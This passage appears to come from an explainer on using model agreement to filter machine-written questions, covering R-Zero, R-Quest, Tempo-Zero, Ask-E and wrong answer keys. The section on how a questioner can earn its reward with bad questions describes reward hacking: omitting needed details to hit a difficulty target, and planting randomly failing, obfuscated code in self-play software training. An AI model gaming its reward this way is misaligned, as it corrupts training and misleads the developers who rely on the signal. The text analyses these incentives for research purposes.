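The extra text doesn't necessarily make mismatches much more informative. In the chemistry study by Dittel and colleagues, showing GPT-4 the surrounding paragraph saved one acceptable question but let two more bad ones through. Having the model try again after a mismatch requires only one more answer, but it will help less with questions that are hard because they require several steps of reasoning.

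People can also review just the mismatches, which takes much less work than reading every question. For *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, 32 models answered 3,173 questions, and volunteers reviewed the 190 (6%) that more than 90% of the models missed. They rejected 41, usually because statistical sources conflicted or several answers were defensible, and confirmed the other 149. Deleting all 190 automatically would have removed more than three sound questions for every bad one.

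In the worked example, reviewers would have to read 178 rejected items to recover the 85 sound ones, or about two for each sound item. Returning those 85 items to the test would make the student's score more realistic, lowering it from 100% to about 91%, because the student would match the key on 822 of 907 items. That score would still include credit for the 57 defective items that passed the check, which the reviewers would never see.

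## What happens when filtered questions are used for training

Training on a defective question changes the model, and in some training loops the changed model then writes and answers the next batch of questions. A defect that passes the filter in one round can therefore affect every later round.

### How R-Zero writes its own exercises

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a loop of this kind. It trains a language model on maths problems without any human-written questions or answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, investigated why its gains don't last. In their experiments, a round of R-Zero went roughly as follows:

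1. Take two copies of a model, a questioner that writes problems and a solver that answers them.
2. Have the solver answer each problem ten times, and treat its most common answer as the key.
3. Train the questioner, giving the highest reward to problems on which half of the solver's answers match the key. Problems worded like others in the batch earn less.
4. Have the trained questioner write 10,000 new problems, and keep those on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers match the key.
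5. Train the solver on these problems, rewarding answers that match the key, and start the next round.

Unlike a blind check, R-Zero doesn't compare the solver's answers with the questioner's answer key. Its prompt asks the questioner for an answer, but the loop ignores it, so agreement only means that the solver's answers match each other. The questioner and solver also start with the same weights, so they are likely to have the same weaknesses. A blind check would keep the questions with the most agreement, but R-Zero discards them because a solver learns little from problems it already finds easy.

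R-Zero's failure rates therefore don't apply to a check between two different models, but the general problem does, because both methods use agreement as evidence that a question is sound. R-Zero shows what can happen when a model trains on questions selected this way.

### The filter that kept the worse questions

Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed the agreement filter were valid.

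"Invalid" here covers both unanswerable and ambiguous questions. Of 1,317 invalid questions that the researchers later classified, 29% were self-contradictory, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information. Wrong answer keys are an additional problem.

The filter made the training data worse. Based on the round-five figures, it kept invalid questions about 1.7 times as often as valid ones, so passing the filter multiplied the odds that a question was valid by about 0.6. In the worked example with 1,000 items, even the student with shared errors multiplied those odds by 2.4. The upper limit on agreement probably explains much of the difference. A solver that can handle a valid question gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement exceeds 80% and the filter rejects the question. Answers to an unanswerable question tend to vary, which puts agreement in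 the middle range that the filter accepts. Selecting for difficulty caused a similar problem in SPARQ.

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on two versions of a dataset. Each version had 1,273 questions, 766 of them valid and identical in both. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the other, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two models did about equally well early in training, but the one trained with the repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91 on seven maths tests, compared with 46.54 for the other. The model had scored 46.17 before any training, so training on the version with invalid questions produced almost no lasting improvement.

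This is good evidence that repairing the questions helped, but not that validity alone made the difference. Repairing an unanswerable question allows it to have a correct key. But a much stronger model wrote the repairs, and its questions may have been better exercises for other reasons.

### A solver that can reject a question

The researchers' remedy, R-Quest, lets the solver answer "invalid". They took questions from five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6 Sol label each one valid or invalid and solve the valid ones. They then trained the solver on 1,943 of these questions. It earned 1 point for a correct answer or a correct rejection, lost half a point for rejecting a valid question, and scored 0 for any other wrong answer. The penalty discourages the solver from rejecting every question that looks hard.

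In the training loop, the solver first judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the verdicts are "invalid", the question is discarded and the questioner loses reward. R-Quest also compares each question with eight others and gives no reward if any of them is essentially the same exercise. R-Zero's penalty for repetition was based only on wording, and by round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of its training questions. A blind check would also miss this kind of repetition because it considers each question separately.

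The table compares the two methods over ten rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions before filtering, round one | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions before filtering, later rounds | 49.0% in round ten | 94.5–97.5% in rounds four to ten |
| Correct majority answers on valid questions, round ten | 2% | 55% |
| Best average test score | 49.10 (round three) | 51.92 (round ten) |
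| Average test score in round ten | 34.60 | 51.92 |

R-Zero's valid share recovered somewhat after round five, but its test scores ended more than 11 points below those of the untrained model. By then its keys had failed as well. Of nearly 100 valid questions in the round-ten sample, the majority answer was right on about two. (A missing answer counted as wrong, so the solver may sometimes have failed to give one at all.)

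R-Quest's solver still supplied the answer keys by majority vote, and in round ten, before the agreement filter, about 45% of the keys for valid questions were wrong. The remedy deals mainly with questions that have no proper answer, and much less with wrong answers to valid questions. It also rejects many valid questions. On 297 test questions, the round-ten solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the published figures imply that it rejected about 40% of the valid ones too. The solver gave only one verdict per question in this test, so the nine-verdict vote may do better.

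GPT-5.6 Sol judged the questions throughout, and people reviewed only some unresolved cases while the training set was being built. R-Quest's solver learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol later judged nearly all of R-Quest's questions valid, so some of the improvement in validity could come from the loop learning what GPT-5.6 Sol accepts. The test scores are firmer evidence because they come from published tests with their own answer keys. Performance again collapsed in the later rounds when the researchers removed the validity judgements but kept the check for repetition, whereas removing the repetition check led to only a mild decline.

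### When a program knows the answer

*Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoided majority voting by training on program-generated videos, such as a shell game in which an object moves around under cups. The program also records every event in each video, so it can compute the correct option for each question. The questioner chooses a recorded event and writes the question and the wrong options, but it can't choose the correct option.

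This allowed the researchers to check what majority voting would have done. Each question had eight answers from the model in training. Across 7,420 such groups, the majority answer was wrong in 52.5%:

| What happened in the group | Share of all groups |
|---|---|
| At least one answer was right but lost the vote | 26.3% |
| All eight answers gave the same wrong option | 14.8% |
| All eight were wrong but they differed | 11.4% |

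So in about a quarter of the groups, no method of choosing among the eight answers could have found the right one. The unanimous errors are the most worrying for a blind check, because a rule requiring full agreement would keep all of them. R-Zero's rule would have discarded them because their agreement exceeds 80%, but it would also have discarded every question the model reliably got right.

These rates are much higher than a quiz maker with a strong student should expect. The answers came from small video models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger one began training with only 25.9% accuracy on held-out questions. All eight answers to each question also came from the same model. The larger model's majority answer was wrong only a little less often than the smaller one's (48.2% against 56.8%).

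Zhu and colleagues report that training with computed answers raised the smaller model's average on twelve tests with real videos from 44.81 to 50.81. Their experiments with parts of the system removed don't include training on majority answers instead, so they show how many answer keys would have been wrong but not how much worse the model would have performed. Questions with computed answers could still be ambiguous. A program checks that exactly one option is right and that the question doesn't give it away, but the questioner writes the wording freely.

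### How a questioner can earn its reward with bad questions

Suppose R-Zero's questioner writes the shirt question without the size of the discount. In five of ten attempts, the solver assumes 20% and answers $100. In the other five, it assumes 25% and answers $106.67. Half the answers agree, so the question earns the highest possible reward for difficulty. If the questioner includes the discount and the solver answers $100 every time, the question earns nothing. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, so the questioner can learn to omit necessary details without intending to cheat.

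A reward for simple agreement would have the opposite problem, because the questioner could earn it with trivial questions, surface cues, or misconceptions that the solver shares.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse a version of this problem in software. In their system, one model plays two roles, planting bugs in real programs and repairing them. The reward for a bug depends on its solve rate s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

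- If the bug fails a set of automatic checks, the reward is −1.
- If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, it is −0.8.
- Otherwise it is 1 − 1.8s, which favours bugs that are hard but not impossible.

With eight attempts per bug, the best solve rate to aim for is roughly one in four or five. The researchers point out that the bug writer could reach this target without posing a real problem, by planting code that fails at random with the right probability and scrambling the rest of the program so that nobody can find it. The repairer would then succeed at the target rate forever without learning anything. Requiring the program to behave the same way on every run wouldn't help, because the code could base its "random" choice on the exact text of each attempted repair.

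The questioner can also stick to one kind of problem and adjust its length. If the solver gets better at long multiplication, the questioner can add digits until the solve rate is back on target. Each question is sound and has a correct key, but the solver learns very little from the set as a whole.

These are theoretical arguments, and the researchers didn't observe the sabotage. Their system improved by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two tests of software repair. It did almost as well when they used a reward that ignored the solve rate and only required bugs to pass the automatic checks. They suspect that a solve rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to teach the bug writer much. That noise would also make the solve rate hard to exploit. R-Zero's growing share of invalid questions fits the incentive argument better, though the questioner could also have deteriorated for other reasons.

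Wei and colleagues recommend basing questions on large collections of real material and keeping the questioner close to its original instructions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to R-Zero's loop by giving the questioner a few human-written examples and including human-written questions in the solver's training.

### A reward that never checks the key

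In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) train only the model that writes the questions. It asks two other models a few trial questions, then writes a final question that one of them should get right and the other wrong. Writing such a question is meant to require a good understanding of the problem.

Ask-E needs an answer key to judge which of the two models is right. When Ask-E is used to test questioners, Gemini 3.1 Pro answers the final question three times, and the question counts only if all three answers agree. In training, the questioner itself answers once in a separate conversation, and that answer is the key. The reward is 1 if exactly one of the two models matches the key, 0.2 if both do and −0.2 if neither does. The reward doesn't depend on whether the key is correct. The researchers deliberately avoided using a stronger model's answers in training because those could pass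 its knowledge on to the questioner, and they wanted to know what asking questions teaches by itself.

An unanswerable question can therefore earn the full reward if one model happens to make the same assumption as the questioner. The reward is also the same whichever model matches the key, although Reflection AI treated a match by only the weaker model as a sign that the key was wrong. The reward does discourage some unclear questions. Pratt and colleagues found it helpful to penalise questions where neither model matched the key, possibly because unclear questions often end up in that group.

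After this training, Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy rose by about three points on one set of competition problems and about one point on two others, and fell by 0.7 points on a fourth. The gains are small, but the model didn't collapse as R-Zero did. One likely reason is that the model never trains on the keys as answers. A wrong key makes a question seem better or worse than it is, whereas in R-Zero it trains the solver to give a wrong answer.

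### Why training can tolerate errors that a test can't

Filtering by agreement can still improve training data. Alberti and colleagues' round-trip filter improved it even though most of the questions it kept were wrong. R-Zero also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by nearly three points before the score declined, but that gain comes from the whole loop, not the filter alone.

Rahman and colleagues tested majority voting on existing questions by rewarding a model only for matching its own most common answer. Models with extra training in maths improved at both maths and science. The others failed. One of them improved at science for a while but collapsed after 500 training steps, converging on a single output that always matched its most common answer.

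Errors that stayed the same throughout training did less damage. When the same researchers replaced up to 30% of correct keys with the model's most common wrong answers, most models did about as well as with clean keys. These wrong keys don't change as the correct keys improve the model. With majority voting, the keys change with the model, so as a mistake becomes more common, it also becomes more likely to be chosen as the key.

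The training method also limits the damage from some wrong keys. Most of these studies use a method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the shirt question has the wrong key $96. If all eight of a model's answers are $100, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If three are $96 and five are $100, training makes the mistaken method more likely. Wrong keys are therefore harmful when they match mistakes the model already makes, and a blind check is most likely to pass those same keys. When a majority vote produces a wrong key, it is always of this kind, because the key is an answer the model gave.

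Other questions with correct keys can correct such a mistake, but only to a limited extent. Zhu and Kang found wrong answers more harmful than Rahman and colleagues did. They tried five modified training algorithms on noisy data, and none did better than the standard one. On AIME contest problems, the models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

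Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) shows that a developer may treat the two uses very differently. For its tests of medical and legal knowledge, one expert wrote each question, a second answered it without seeing the first's answer, and a third settled disagreements. This process corrected about 20% of the original questions or answers, often by removing an ambiguity or adding a missing condition.

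Yandex's training data included machine-written questions that had no such review, and some were ambiguous. One question, in Russian, could mean how many eggs crows lay, how long they incubate them or when they breed. The answer gave the number of eggs, and after training, the model also gave the number of eggs when asked how long incubation takes. The company rewrote the training questions and answers in a variety of styles and contexts, and the problem disappeared in the few examples it tried. This repair didn't require an expert to read every question.

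A developer can also check whether defective training questions have harmed a model by testing it on sound ones. Li and colleagues saw R-Zero getting worse this way, and the solver's agreement with its own answers would not have revealed the decline. A wrong answer key in the test directly changes the score, and training the model on more questions won't correct that error.
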